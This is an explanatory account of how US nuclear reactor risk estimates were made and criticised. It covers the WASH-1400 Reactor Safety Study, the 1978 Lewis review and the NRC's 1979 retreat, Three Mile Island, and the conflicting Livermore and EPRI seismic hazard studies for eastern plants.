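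A less prominent table in the NRC summary lists two expected deaths a year from reactors among the 15 million people living near them. That is an annual risk of 1 in 7.5 million per person, more than 600 times the advertised risk, and delayed cancers probably account for the difference. Two deaths a year is still tiny compared with the 4,200 from motor vehicles in the same population. The team could have included the cancers and still reported that reactors were much safer than cars on average.

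The press release mentioned delayed effects but said that most would be hard to detect against the normal rate of disease. About 17,000 of the 10 million exposed people would die of cancer each year anyway, and the accident would add 170 deaths to that total, an increase of 1 per cent. Those additional deaths would be real even though statisticians might be unable to identify the victims. Reviewers of the draft had repeatedly asked the team to label the deaths in its charts "early fatalities". Lewis and colleagues call the team's failure to respond an "egregious" case. They consider omitting the later deaths as wrong as simply adding them to the early ones.

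The charts included contaminated land only as part of the cost of property damage. In the text, the estimated chance of an accident that would force people to leave 20 square miles was 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 1,000 a year for the whole fleet. The largest accident might force people to leave 290 square miles and require checks on milk and crops over an area about 50 times larger.

### What the yearly average hides

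An annual chance of death averages a rare catastrophe over many people and many years without one. The largest accident in the study would kill 3,300 people promptly, with a probability of one in a billion per reactor-year. Across 100 reactors, this adds about 0.0003 deaths to the yearly average. Lightning kills about eight of the 15 million people living near the reactors each year. It looks far worse by this measure, although no lightning strike could kill thousands of people or force a district to evacuate.

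The charts showed large accidents separately from small ones, at least for prompt deaths, but the figure of 1 in 5 billion combined them all. The summary also listed the "most likely" consequences of a meltdown as less than one death, less than one injury and less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. That may be correct for a typical meltdown, but nearly all of the expected harm came from less typical ones.

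### Udall's letters and the 1977 critique

Critics had objected to the publicity before the final report appeared. The Harvard Crimson's *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC* (1974) reports that the Union and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, complained about public summaries of the draft. They said the draft's "restrictions, limitations and uncertainties have all dwindled and vanished".

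Morris Udall, who chaired the House subcommittee on energy and the environment, held a hearing on the study in June 1976. He then sent eleven points to the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which answered seven in July and took up the other four in December. He also wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its Executive Summary. According to Hendrie, those letters led the agency to appoint a review group in July 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

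The Union published its own book-length review, *The risks of nuclear power reactors* (Kendall, Hubbard and Minor, 1977). *Cambridge-Based Scientists Predict Nuclear Related Deaths* (Brown, 1977) reported its main figures. With a large nuclear programme, perhaps 1,000 plants by 2000, the country could expect more than 14,000 deaths from accidents before the end of the century. There might be a 1 per cent chance of an accident that killed nearly 100,000 people, most through cancer. Henry Kendall, the physicist who led the review, expected one to three major accidents by 2000.

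These figures also came from calculation and judgment. They are totals of prompt and delayed deaths across a hypothetical fleet over more than 20 years. The risk looks large when stated this way and small when stated as one person's yearly chance of prompt death. The United States built only about a tenth of the 1,000 plants, so its later record does not directly test the forecast.

Douglas Cooper, a Harvard environmental physicist who had advised the NRC, told Brown that the study had, if anything, overstated the consequences. For example, he said the team had to assume one of the 20 worst weather situations instead of average weather. His example is hard to reconcile with the Executive Summary, which describes a calculation that combined many types of weather, with probabilities based on records at reactor sites.

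The Union also accused the study team of dishonesty over quality assurance, the checks that a plant's construction and equipment match its design. A team member named Gilbert had written in internal memoranda that the team could either collect only evidence that the checks worked or examine the defects that inspectors had found. He recommended examining the defects, but the final report left out the long section on the subject. The team said the section was not relevant to its task. Gilbert told the review group that leaving it out was right, because opponents could have misused the facts.

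Lewis and colleagues rejected the charge because the team had decided against the dishonest approach, but they strongly disapproved of the team for considering it. One of the reviewers, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, dissociated himself from this part of the review. Gilbert's explanation suggests that at least one member of the team thought public reaction was a proper reason to omit evidence, though it does not prove dishonesty.

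### Why people do not rank hazards by expected deaths

Two risks with the same probability can feel very different. The review group quoted John Maynard Keynes on the naturalist Buffon, who considered a 1 in 10,000 chance negligible because a healthy man of 56 ignores the same chance of dying that day. The historian Edward Gibbon asked whether that man would be "perfectly easy" if a lottery were about to be drawn to decide who would die, and one of the 10,000 tickets had his name on it.

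For *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, motor vehicles, X-rays and nuclear power. The groups were 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a business and professional club, and 15 risk experts. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with about 0.5 to 0.6 for the lay groups.

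In this disagreement, the League members and students were apparently judging nuclear power by its worst case, which a yearly average does not show. Mistaken beliefs about ordinary death rates do not explain the disagreement. When the psychologists asked how many Americans each hazard would kill in an average year, the League members and students gave their lowest estimate for nuclear power, although they had rated it the most risky. When asked how many times more people would die in a particularly disastrous year, they answered about 100 times on average for nuclear power and a small multiple for most other hazards.

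*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), an earlier study by the same three psychologists and two colleagues, took its title from Starr's question. Participants rated 30 hazards on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how well scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. They rated nuclear power near the extreme on most of these qualities, seeing it as involuntary, unfamiliar, dreaded and potentially catastrophic. Driving kills far more people, but it is familiar, and drivers feel in control.

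The samples were small and unrepresentative. The respondents may have overestimated the chance of a catastrophe, in which case better evidence might change their minds. Or they may consider 5,000 deaths in one accident worse than 5,000 deaths spread over many years, a preference that the steep slope of Farmer's curve had allowed for. An estimate of expected deaths does not address that objection. The surveys are therefore good evidence that Starr's common scale left out things people cared about, but they do little to show that the public was irrational.

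### Conditions for a fair comparison

People still need comparisons, because few readers can tell what separates 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million without an example. Astronomers later met the same difficulty when they designed asteroid warning scales. Governments also have to choose between hazards when they spend money on safety. Lewis and colleagues thought it would have been proper for the NRC to compare reactors with other risks in a separate document, but they objected to presenting a soothing comparison as a summary of the study. They also pointed out that cars, air travel and electricity each have a mix of risks and benefits that differs from nuclear power's.

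In January 1979, Hendrie sent Congress the instructions for NRC staff who compared the study's overall results with other risks. Staff had to indicate the wide range of uncertainty and note how difficult it is to place high confidence in estimates "well below the values set by experience". The second requirement is more demanding because it applies to nearly every probability on the nuclear lines.

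In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Slovic wrote a risk communication manual for managers of chemical plants. They recommended comparing a risk with the same risk at an earlier date, with a regulatory standard, or with other estimates of it. Their next choice was a comparison among the alternatives open to the decision maker. For a reactor, these would include a coal-fired power station, and the Lewis group had already urged the government to assess the risks of other ways of generating electricity. They ranked comparisons with unrelated risks, such as driving or lightning, as the least acceptable. The 1975 table of individual risks is made up of such comparisons.

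This ranking was based more on the writers' experience than on experiments. In 1990 Emilie Roth and colleagues, including Fischhoff, tested it by asking several groups to judge 14 comparisons that a plant manager might use. They found no correlation between the groups' judgments and the manual's predictions. Communicators may therefore not be able to predict which comparisons an audience will accept. They can still count the same kinds of harm on both sides, show the size of the worst case and mark which figures come from a model.

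## The 1978 Lewis review and the regulator's 1979 retreat

In March 1977, Morris Udall first asked the NRC for a new summary of WASH-1400, prepared by a group that included outside critics. The commissioners refused because the existing summary recorded the study team's own views, which a new summary would not change. They instead offered an independent review of the experts' comments and of later progress in risk assessment. Udall accepted in June but insisted that the reviewers explain what the study did and did not show about reactor safety.

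### Who reviewed the study

Saul Levine, who had advised Congress to request the study, was by then the NRC's director of research. He recruited Harold Lewis as chairman, and the two redrafted the charter and proposed the members, whom the commissioners approved. Under the charter, the group was to clarify the study's achievements and limitations, assess the experts' comments and the team's responses, examine the state of the method, and recommend whether and how regulators should use it.

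The seven members included critics and defenders of the study. Lewis had worked with Frank von Hippel and with Robert Budnitz of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory on a 1975 review of reactor safety for the American Physical Society. Herbert Kouts had directed safety research at the AEC and then the NRC. Walter Loewenstein headed the safety department of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the American electric utilities. The others were William Rowe of the Environmental Protection Agency and Fredrik Zachariasen, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology.

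These ties could have made the group lenient, especially since Budnitz became deputy director of Levine's office a month before the group reported in September 1978. Lewis told the NRC's chairman that the commissioners had never tried to influence the work, and the severity of the findings supports his account.

### Errors in both directions

The group could not tell whether the study's meltdown probability was too high or too low. It was certain that the study's stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small, but could not say by how much. Lewis and colleagues wrote that they did not have time to produce another number.

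The Lewis reviewers had found errors in both directions and could not work out their net effect. The study team had often chosen cautious values out of regulatory habit and had given operators little credit for improvising in an emergency. Both choices raised the estimate, but missing important accidents or underestimating common-cause failures would have lowered it.

Some faults mattered little. The team had fitted lognormal curves to data that did not look lognormal, but the group thought this would rarely distort a value by more than a factor of two or three. The team had also "smoothed" its results by increasing the probability of each category of radioactive release by 10 per cent of the probability of the neighbouring categories. The group called this "plain wrong" and remarked that there would have been an outcry if the smoothing had lowered the estimated risk instead of raising it.

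Other faults were more serious. The team had sometimes derived an entire distribution from a few data points. It had extended its results from two plants to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. At Peach Bottom, an automatic pump trip made a failed shutdown ten times less likely to end in a meltdown, but many other reactors had no such device.

The team had defended its fault trees with 50 cases in which predicted and observed failure rates agreed within a factor of four. The group replied that the successful predictions were for simple devices, such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single part with a known rate. The comparison therefore supports the estimates for whole safety systems much less than it seemed to.

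### Three control rods

The group most harshly criticised the square-root rule for common-cause failures. They examined its use for three neighbouring control rods in a boiling-water reactor, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10^−12. If one failure in a hundred disables all three, the probability is 10^−6. The Reactor Safety Study took the geometric mean, 10^−9.

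The group wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower extreme was absurdly low, and nothing suggested that the truth lay midway between the two extremes. An ordinary average would have given 5 × 10^−7, 500 times higher than the procedure's result.

The group thought a later NRC staff report used a better method. It started from an actual failure at the Kahl reactor in West Germany, where a badly cured plastic coating had made all the new relays in the shutdown circuit defective. One failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign operation gives a rate of 1.5 × 10^−3 per reactor-year. With monthly tests, such a defect would stay hidden for about two weeks on average. The chance that the system would be disabled when a disturbance occurred was therefore about 6 × 10^−5, four to five times the study's estimate for the shutdown system. One event is weak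 evidence, but a similar problem had appeared in tests at the Monticello plant in Minnesota before it started operating.

Where both data and theory were this weak, the group preferred upper and lower bounds to a single number. For common-cause failures, it recommended defending plants directly against the events that start them, such as fires, earthquakes, floods and human error. Most of these events can be listed, but they might combine with other failures in too many ways to trace.

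### An inscrutable report

The group considered expert review the best check on such a complex calculation, but found the study very difficult to review. Lewis and colleagues compared finding the basis of a calculation to "the search for the verb in a German sentence". The report was nearly a foot thick and had no index. Some 30 pages on common-cause failures appeared twice, and a third passage referred readers to both copies without indicating that they were identical.

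The team had also responded poorly to valid criticism. One company that reviewed the draft counted 45 deficiencies and judged that 34 remained in the final version. When other reviewers asked about contaminated groundwater, the team replied that strontium-90 in a small river would stay well below the permitted concentration. Lewis's group repeated the calculation with the study's own numbers and got ten times the limit.

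Reviewers were partly to blame, because many had mixed technical points with opinions about nuclear power. The Lewis group considered some comments "beneath notice". Most people with the necessary expertise worked in the reactor industry, where they had reasons not to criticise the study openly.

### When to trust a judgment

The group accepted subjective probabilities in principle, writing that without them the study could have reached no numerical conclusions about failure. It compared them to the odds at a racecourse just before the start, which reflect the beliefs of handicappers and bettors and agree remarkably well with the results over many races. It concluded that judgments can be accurate when they come from people with long experience of the system.

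By this standard, the study had often used judgment in the right place. Engineers had estimated the probabilities of single steps in a sequence, many of them similar to events they had seen, instead of guessing the probability of a meltdown directly. The group said the rupture of a reactor vessel was an exception because nobody had any experience of it, and advised extra caution with any result that depended heavily on an estimate made without such experience.

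The comparison with racing also has limits that the group did not discuss. Bettors learn the result within minutes and can check their odds against thousands of races, but an engineer who puts the chance of a valve failure at 1 in 10,000 may never learn whether the figure was right. Even if engineers judge each step well, the steps may not be independent, and the analyst may have missed some routes to an accident.

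### The fire at Browns Ferry

The fire of 22 March 1975 tested the study on both points. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cable insulation, and the fire disabled safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Seven of one reactor's 11 pressure relief valves failed early. The other four failed after five and a half hours, and the only remaining source of water was a small pump meant for another purpose. Workers repaired the valves in time.

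After the fire, the study team calculated that such a fire had about a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. To do this, it needed the probability that the last four valves would have failed sooner, when the reactor was hotter. It assumed that the valves failed at random at a constant rate, with an average life of five and a half hours. This gives a 63 per cent chance of failure within five and a half hours.

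Lewis and colleagues explained that the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which ran out because operators kept using the valves. By the team's reasoning, a car that had gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next. Lewis's group declined to say whether the fire was a near miss, since few of the events in it were random enough for a probability calculation.

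The group was unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little to the risk as the study claimed. It was more reassuring that the operators had saved the reactor from the fire by improvising. But the builders had broken the rules for separating cables, which raised doubts about whether other plants matched the designs analysts were studying.

### A sound method and a dissent

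Despite these criticisms, the group judged the method of event trees and fault trees sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. The group argued that it was a mistake to call the method fundamentally flawed, because it is only an application of logic. The study was still the most complete single picture of accident probabilities, and it had already led plant owners to deal with the check-valve problem found at Surry. But neither the NRC's research nor its regulation adequately reflected the study's findings about small leaks, transients and human error.

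In a footnote to this endorsement, von Hippel doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the chance of a meltdown was "well below the limit set by experience". The largest reactors had about 300 reactor-years of commercial operation, which put that limit at 1 in 100 per reactor-year, 200 times the study's estimate.

The group disagreed about accidents that nobody had thought of. It accepted that no tree can be complete, and asked only for reasonable assurance that the omissions were small. Some members thought unknown sequences could at most multiply the risk by a small factor, since no sequence found since 1975 would double it. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. Von Hippel's position is hard to answer because his colleagues agreed that the error bands were too narrow but could not say how wide they should be.

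### What the NRC withdrew and what it kept

The NRC accepted the Lewis group's findings on 18 January 1979. In the policy statement that Hendrie sent to Congress, it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary and agreed that the expert review of the study had been inadequate. It also said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable. This went further than the Lewis group, which had warned only against using the absolute values uncritically.

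The NRC did not reject the whole study. It told its staff to keep using parts of it where the data and techniques were good enough, and supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the general name for this kind of calculation. The instructions to staff distinguished between absolute and relative uses:

| Use of the numbers | Instruction to NRC staff |
|---|---|
| Ranking accident sequences at nuclear plants | Allowed if the cases are similar enough for thin data not to spoil the comparison |
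| Comparing alternative designs or requirements | Allowed if staff explicitly consider the group's criticisms |
| Estimating a subsystem's absolute chance of failure | Only with adequate data and either a measured uncertainty or a cautious analysis |
| Making the study's event probabilities the main basis of a regulatory decision | Forbidden |

Staff also had to find out how far earlier licensing decisions had relied on the study. Anyone who asked for a copy would now also receive the Lewis report and the policy statement.

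### When a ranking is safer than a total

A ranking of accidents by probability can be right even if every probability in it is wrong. If an analyst underestimates the failure rate of every pump by a factor of three, the estimated chance of each accident that depends on one pump failure is also three times too low, and the order of those accidents stays the same. A ranking is also enough for an inspector who must decide which valve to test first.

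This protection works only when the errors are shared. If the estimates for small and large pipe breaks at Surry, 2 × 10^−5 and 3 × 10^−6, follow lognormal distributions with independent errors and error factors of 5, there is about a 1 in 12 chance that large breaks are the greater danger. With error factors of 10, the chance is 1 in 6. The estimates for loss of the outside grid and failure of the check valves were closer, at 6 × 10^−6 and 4 × 10^−6. Even with error factors of 5, the chance that their order is wrong is nearly 40 per cent.

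A ranking also cannot include an accident that the analysts left out, as happened with fires. Nor can a legislature tell from a ranking whether reactors are safe enough to license or insure. Udall had objected to the study partly because supporters of the Price-Anderson Act used it as assurance that reactors were safe enough.

### The industry's reply

Several of the disputants appeared in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report broadcast on American television on 23 January 1979. John Taylor of Westinghouse, a major reactor manufacturer, denied that the NRC had abandoned the study. He said the industry relied on engineering standards, backup systems and inspection, and had not relaxed its designs because of the study's low estimates. Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that the claim of proven reactor safety had "essentially been demolished". He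 added that reactors might or might not be unsafe, and that nobody could prove they were. Lewis thought the review showed that people knew less about reactor safety than they had believed, but not that reactors were more dangerous.

The NRC now had to explain why it licensed reactors without a reliable estimate of the risk. In *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, Commissioner Gilinsky (1979) told his colleagues that they should have published a brief explanation long before. He expected it to rely on the safety record, the NRC's review of design and construction, and close monitoring of operating experience.

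In its response to the Lewis group, the utilities' research institute, EPRI, agreed with most of the criticisms but disputed the group's treatment of failed shutdowns and its refusal to say whether the study's results were too high or too low. EPRI concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small, and that at worst the results were too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

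If the study's mean was about 1 in 11,000 per reactor-year, EPRI's correction makes it about 1 in 130,000. EPRI had an interest in a low figure, and its safety director had signed the Lewis report, which found no basis for saying whether the study's estimate was too high or too low. Someone can know that an estimate is too high and still be very unsure of the true value, but a factor of four at worst is a strong claim about accidents that the analysts may not have imagined.

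### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant. The reactor shut down, but a relief valve that had opened to reduce the pressure stuck open, and cooling water escaped. The emergency cooling started automatically. The operators, misled by their instruments, thought the system held too much water and cut the flow back. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and very little radioactive material escaped.

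The accident combined a transient, a small leak and human error. Lewis and colleagues had accused the NRC six months earlier of neglecting all three. The accident is good evidence that the study was right to rank small breaks above large ones as a source of risk, though it cannot confirm the exact share of the risk from each.

The accident suggests that the study's central estimate was too low, and it is even stronger evidence against EPRI's corrected mean. If commercial reactors in the United States had by then run for about 400 reactor-years, the central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implied only a 2 per cent chance of a meltdown in that time. The study's upper limit of 1 in 3,300 implied 11 per cent, and EPRI's mean implied about 0.3 per cent. An early accident could still have been bad luck, and later meltdowns provide a larger sample.

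This test depends on counting Three Mile Island as a meltdown. It counts under the study's own rule, which treated any melting as complete. If a meltdown requires the core to melt through its vessel, none had occurred, and the record did not contradict the estimate. The reactor also came from a different manufacturer than Surry's, so the accident tested the extension of the estimate to other plants as much as the original calculation.

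The Lewis group suspected that the study had underrated operators' ability to rescue a reactor, as operators had done at Browns Ferry. It admitted that they might also make an accident much worse, in ways that are hard to analyse. At Three Mile Island, operators did make the accident worse by reducing the flow from a cooling system that was working.

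## Why two expert studies disagreed about earthquakes at eastern US reactors

The reviewers of WASH-1400 doubted its claim that earthquakes added little to the risk of a meltdown. Most American reactors are east of the Rocky Mountains, where large earthquakes are so rare that nobody can count how often one strikes a given place.

After reconsidering the earthquake that hit Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886, the US Geological Survey advised the NRC in 1982 that a similar one might strike there or elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, later concluded that this advice had led to two large studies, one by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the NRC and one by EPRI, the utilities' research institute. The two studies reached very different answers, even though both drew on competent scientists and much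 the same data.

### From earthquake zones to a hazard curve

For many years, engineers had designed plants to withstand a single chosen earthquake. They picked a source, the largest earthquake it might produce, and a formula for how shaking weakens with distance. This deterministic method usually leaves out how often such an earthquake occurs. Livermore and EPRI instead used probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which adds up the effects of every earthquake that could shake the site.

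*Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel 1994) describes the steps. Experts first draw a map of source zones and estimate how often each zone produces earthquakes of different sizes. They use the Gutenberg-Richter relation, log N = a − bm, where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more. If b is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. They also choose a maximum magnitude for each zone. Other experts supply ground-motion models, which estimate the shaking at a site from an earthquake's magnitude and distance.

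Suppose a zone has an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more once in 100 years, one of magnitude 6 or more once in 1,000 years, and none above 7. Earthquakes between 5 and 6 then occur 0.009 times a year, and larger ones 0.001 times. The ground-motion model might give the smaller ones a 1 in 200 chance of shaking the site harder than 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, and the larger ones a 1 in 40 chance. The annual exceedance probability for 0.2g is

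0.009/200 + 0.001/40 = 7 × 10^−5,

or about 1 in 14,000. Analysts add the results for all zones and repeat the sum for weaker and stronger shaking, which gives a hazard curve. Different experts' inputs give different curves, so a study reports a mean, a median and percentiles.

### Eleven experts or six teams

An earlier Livermore report, *Seismic hazard analysis application of methodology, results, and sensitivity studies*, said its most important conclusion was that expert opinion could supplement the sparse eastern data. The NRC then paid for a study of every operating plant in the region and recommended that the industry do its own study for comparison. The two organisations collected expert judgments differently.

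| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The NRC | A group of nuclear utilities |
| Reactor sites covered | 69 | 56 |
| Source of earthquake rates | 11 individual experts | Six teams of experts |
| Source of ground-motion estimates | Five experts, each with several models | Three models, selected after a workshop |

Livermore paired each of its 11 earthquake experts with each of its five ground-motion experts, which gave 55 combinations, and did not discard the extreme ones. EPRI's design probably produced narrower ranges, because a team may settle some of its differences before it answers. The Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992), a standard for the department's own nuclear facilities, warned that EPRI might have understated the uncertainty in ground motion by selecting only three models. This was a serious concern because the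 Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 volumes on the Livermore study identified ground-motion modelling as the main source of uncertainty.

Both studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order of danger, but Livermore's mean probabilities were consistently higher. Hanks (1997) reported in *Imperfect science* that the means differed by a factor of 100 or more at several sites. He also wrote that the medians generally agreed, but the National Research Council panel on which he served plotted the hazard at three widely separated sites, and Livermore's median was well above EPRI's at two of them.

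The Department of Energy calculated the ratio of Livermore's median to EPRI's at each site, for shaking of 0.2g. It did this with and without Livermore's fifth ground-motion expert, whose model was in dispute.

| Nuclear sites | Typical (median) ratio, all experts | Typical ratio without the fifth expert | Average ratio, all experts | Average ratio without the fifth expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
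| All | 1.67 | 1.06 | 2.78 | 1.69 |
| On rock | 1.75 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 1.29 |
| On soil | 1.68 | 1.24 | 3.59 | 2.30 |
| All except the Gulf Coast | 1.62 | 1.01 | 1.99 | 1.22 |

At a typical site, the medians agreed within a factor of two. The average ratios are higher because a few sites, especially those on soil and along the Gulf Coast, had much larger ratios. Hanks's statement therefore holds for most sites, and the panel's three plots are compatible with it. Even the average ratio of 2.78 is small compared with the hundredfold gaps between some of the means.

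### One expert in five

Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 10^−5 and a fifth puts it at 10^−3. The median is 10^−5, or 1 in 100,000. The mean is

(4 × 10^−5 + 10^−3)/5 = 2.1 × 10^−4,

or about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth expert supplies 96 per cent of it. If the fifth expert had been just as far from the others in the other direction, at 10^−7, the mean would have been 8 × 10^−6, only a fifth below the others' estimate. An expert who is unusually worried can therefore multiply the mean, while one who is unusually confident hardly changes it.

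The mean is still the right estimate for anyone who thinks there is a one in five chance that the fifth expert is correct. That expert's estimate stops dominating the mean only when its weight falls below about 1 per cent, so a critic who wants to disregard it must be about 99 per cent sure that it is wrong. Using the median avoids this question, because the median does not depend on how far the fifth expert is from the rest. It would still be 10^−5 if that expert expected damaging shaking every ten years.

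Livermore had acknowledged in 1987 that its fifth ground-motion expert could dominate the upper percentiles of its results, particularly at rock sites. The Department of Energy summarised the objections of two consultants, McCann and McGuire, who questioned how the expert had derived a model of eastern shaking from western records and how well it fitted the strong shaking recorded in the East. The department thought Livermore's mean curve might be unrealistic. It recommended using the medians of both studies and leaving out the fifth expert.

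These objections concern evidence, which is a better reason to discount a model than its high results. But the department gave the model no weight, a much stronger step than giving it less than a fifth. The eastern records could show that the model fitted the available data poorly, but those data were sparse, and the large earthquakes that matter most to a reactor were the rarest. The department also replaced means with medians, although the mean gives the expected frequency of damaging shaking.

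### Two targets for one rule

In October 1992 the NRC proposed that applicants for new reactor sites use probabilistic analysis alongside the deterministic method. Each plant has a safe shutdown earthquake, the level of shaking that its safety systems must survive. The proposal required the yearly chance of exceeding this level at a new plant to be lower than the median for existing plants. The NRC chose this comparison over a fixed limit because two respectable studies gave conflicting probabilities. The draft guidance gave a different target for each study, for example 1 in 10,000 with Livermore's results and 3 in 100,000 with EPRI's.

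Such a rule works only if the studies compare sites correctly, but their absolute probabilities need not be right. The NRC made the same distinction in 1979 when it told its staff how to use WASH-1400. The rule also assumes that existing plants are safe enough. Keaton (1993), in *Comments by the Association of Engineering Geologists*, objected that public decision-makers had never widely accepted the level of risk at those plants.

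Keaton's association, which had about 3,000 members, wanted the NRC to keep the deterministic method as the only requirement. It argued that opponents of a reactor would hire experts more pessimistic than the applicant's. It also asked why the least cautious expert should count as much as the most cautious. As an example of a misleading calculation, it described estimating the chance of a volcanic eruption in Houston from the worldwide rate of eruptions and the Earth's surface area.

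The deterministic method did not avoid these difficulties. The NRC pointed out that experts using it often chose very different earthquakes for the same region. Choosing a single earthquake hides this disagreement but does not resolve it. The association conceded that the old rules also contained a hidden probability. Those rules treated a fault as safe if it had not moved at the surface in the past 35,000 years and had moved there no more than once in the past 500,000, which the association called an explicit statement of acceptable risk.

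### The 1987 comparison and the new interviews

The NRC had already paid Livermore to explain the gap. Bernreuter, Mensing and Savy (1987) compared the two studies in *Seismic Hazard Characterization of the Eastern United States*, while both were still under way. They found that the studies had used different ground-motion models and different minimum earthquake sizes, and that only Livermore had corrected for local soil. The National Research Council panel observed that the comparison explained how the calculations differed, but not why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs.

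Livermore's researchers later traced part of the disagreement to their own questionnaires. They had asked each expert for a and b, the two numbers in the Gutenberg-Richter relation, and then for the uncertainty in each. Small errors in a and b can combine, so an expert with a good idea of how often small earthquakes occur might still produce absurd rates for large ones.

For example, if a is 3 and b is 1, a zone has an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more once in 10,000 years. If the expert allows a to be 3.2 and b to be 0.8, the zone has one every 250 years, a rate 40 times higher. The second pair also implies about 1.6 earthquakes a year of magnitude 3.75 or more, compared with one every five or six years for the first pair. A few decades of instrument records could rule out that higher rate. But the questionnaire treated the errors in a and b separately, so the calculation could use such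 combinations.

In 1992 Livermore interviewed the earthquake experts individually. Each expert received recurrence curves based on the last 30 to 40 years of instrument records, which cover small earthquakes well, and on about 300 years of historical records, which are more useful for large ones. The interviewers explained the problem with the first questionnaire, then asked directly for the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes, 3.75 and a value three-quarters of the way from 3.75 to the expert's maximum. The expert gave a median and a range for each magnitude, and Livermore checked the answers against past earthquakes.

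Every expert's range narrowed significantly at all magnitudes, while the preferred values hardly changed. The ground-motion experts attended a workshop on recent research and then estimated the shaking for particular magnitudes and distances. Livermore combined their answers into a composite model.

The new inputs reduced the mean probability of exceeding 0.2g by a factor of 5 to 30. According to Sobel, the new earthquake rates alone reduced it by a factor of about 5, and the new ground-motion estimates alone by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site. Narrower ranges can lower a mean this much even if no one changes their best guess, but the medians fell too, at least at Seabrook in New Hampshire and Pilgrim in Massachusetts, the two plants for which Sobel plots the old and new response spectra together.

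Considerable uncertainty remained. The revised estimates for four plants, at shaking of 250 centimetres per second squared (about 0.25g), show how much.

| Plant | Median chance per year | Mean chance per year | 85th percentile divided by 15th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas Nuclear One | 1 in 61,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 80 |
| Beaver Valley, Pennsylvania | 1 in 55,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 127 |
| Bellefonte, Alabama | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 18 |
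| Big Rock Point, Michigan | 1 in 134,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 116 |

Bellefonte was about twice as dangerous as Arkansas or Beaver Valley by the median, but the three were almost equal by the mean because the experts were less certain about Arkansas and Beaver Valley. The choice between mean and median also affects how strong a plant has to be. A designer at the Arkansas plant who wanted shaking to exceed the design level only once in 10,000 years would set that level at about 0.22g using the mean curve or 0.12g using the median curve, interpolating from Sobel's tables.

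### Truth or agreement

The new interviews corrected a mistake in the first questionnaire, which had let the calculation use earthquake rates that contradicted the records. The mistake was clear without EPRI's results, so the smaller contribution from earthquake rates is good evidence that Livermore's original means were too high.

The case for the new ground-motion estimates is weaker. The effect of the revision varied greatly between sites, and the experts gave their new answers after a joint workshop. The workshop may have taught them something, but it may also have made their views more alike. Sobel records that the earthquake experts felt more comfortable with the new procedure, but that doesn't show their estimates were more accurate. Livermore did not ask them to redraw their source zones, so any shared error in the maps remained.

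Agreement with EPRI also doesn't prove that the new figures were right. EPRI's ranges may have been too narrow, and both studies drew on the same sparse earthquake history. The Department of Energy noted that neither study had adequately modelled the New Madrid seismic zone in Missouri as a long line of possible sources, so it excluded its nearby site at Paducah, Kentucky, from the guidance.

Accounts differ on how closely the two studies agreed after 1993. The National Research Council panel wrote that the gap between the means had shrunk from orders of magnitude to small factors, which it considered satisfactory. The Livermore report *Comparison of the PSHA results of the 1993-EUS-update and the 1998-TIP studies* still described the differences from EPRI as substantial. The two accounts may be compatible, since Sobel reported that the largest remaining differences were at soil sites and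 in areas with few earthquakes.

Analysts cannot settle the disagreement soon by observing earthquakes. By the 3/N rule, they would need 30,000 years of records without an exceedance to show that a site's annual exceedance probability is below 1 in 10,000. Even if all 69 sites had the same probability and analysts pooled their records, they would need more than 400 years.

### The 1997 guidelines

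In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis group, chaired it. Some sponsors wanted the committee to reconcile the two studies, but it decided to design a better procedure rather than determine which study was correct. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded that such studies differed mainly because of procedure, not earth science. They also wrote that nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation for the gap between the Livermore and EPRI studies.

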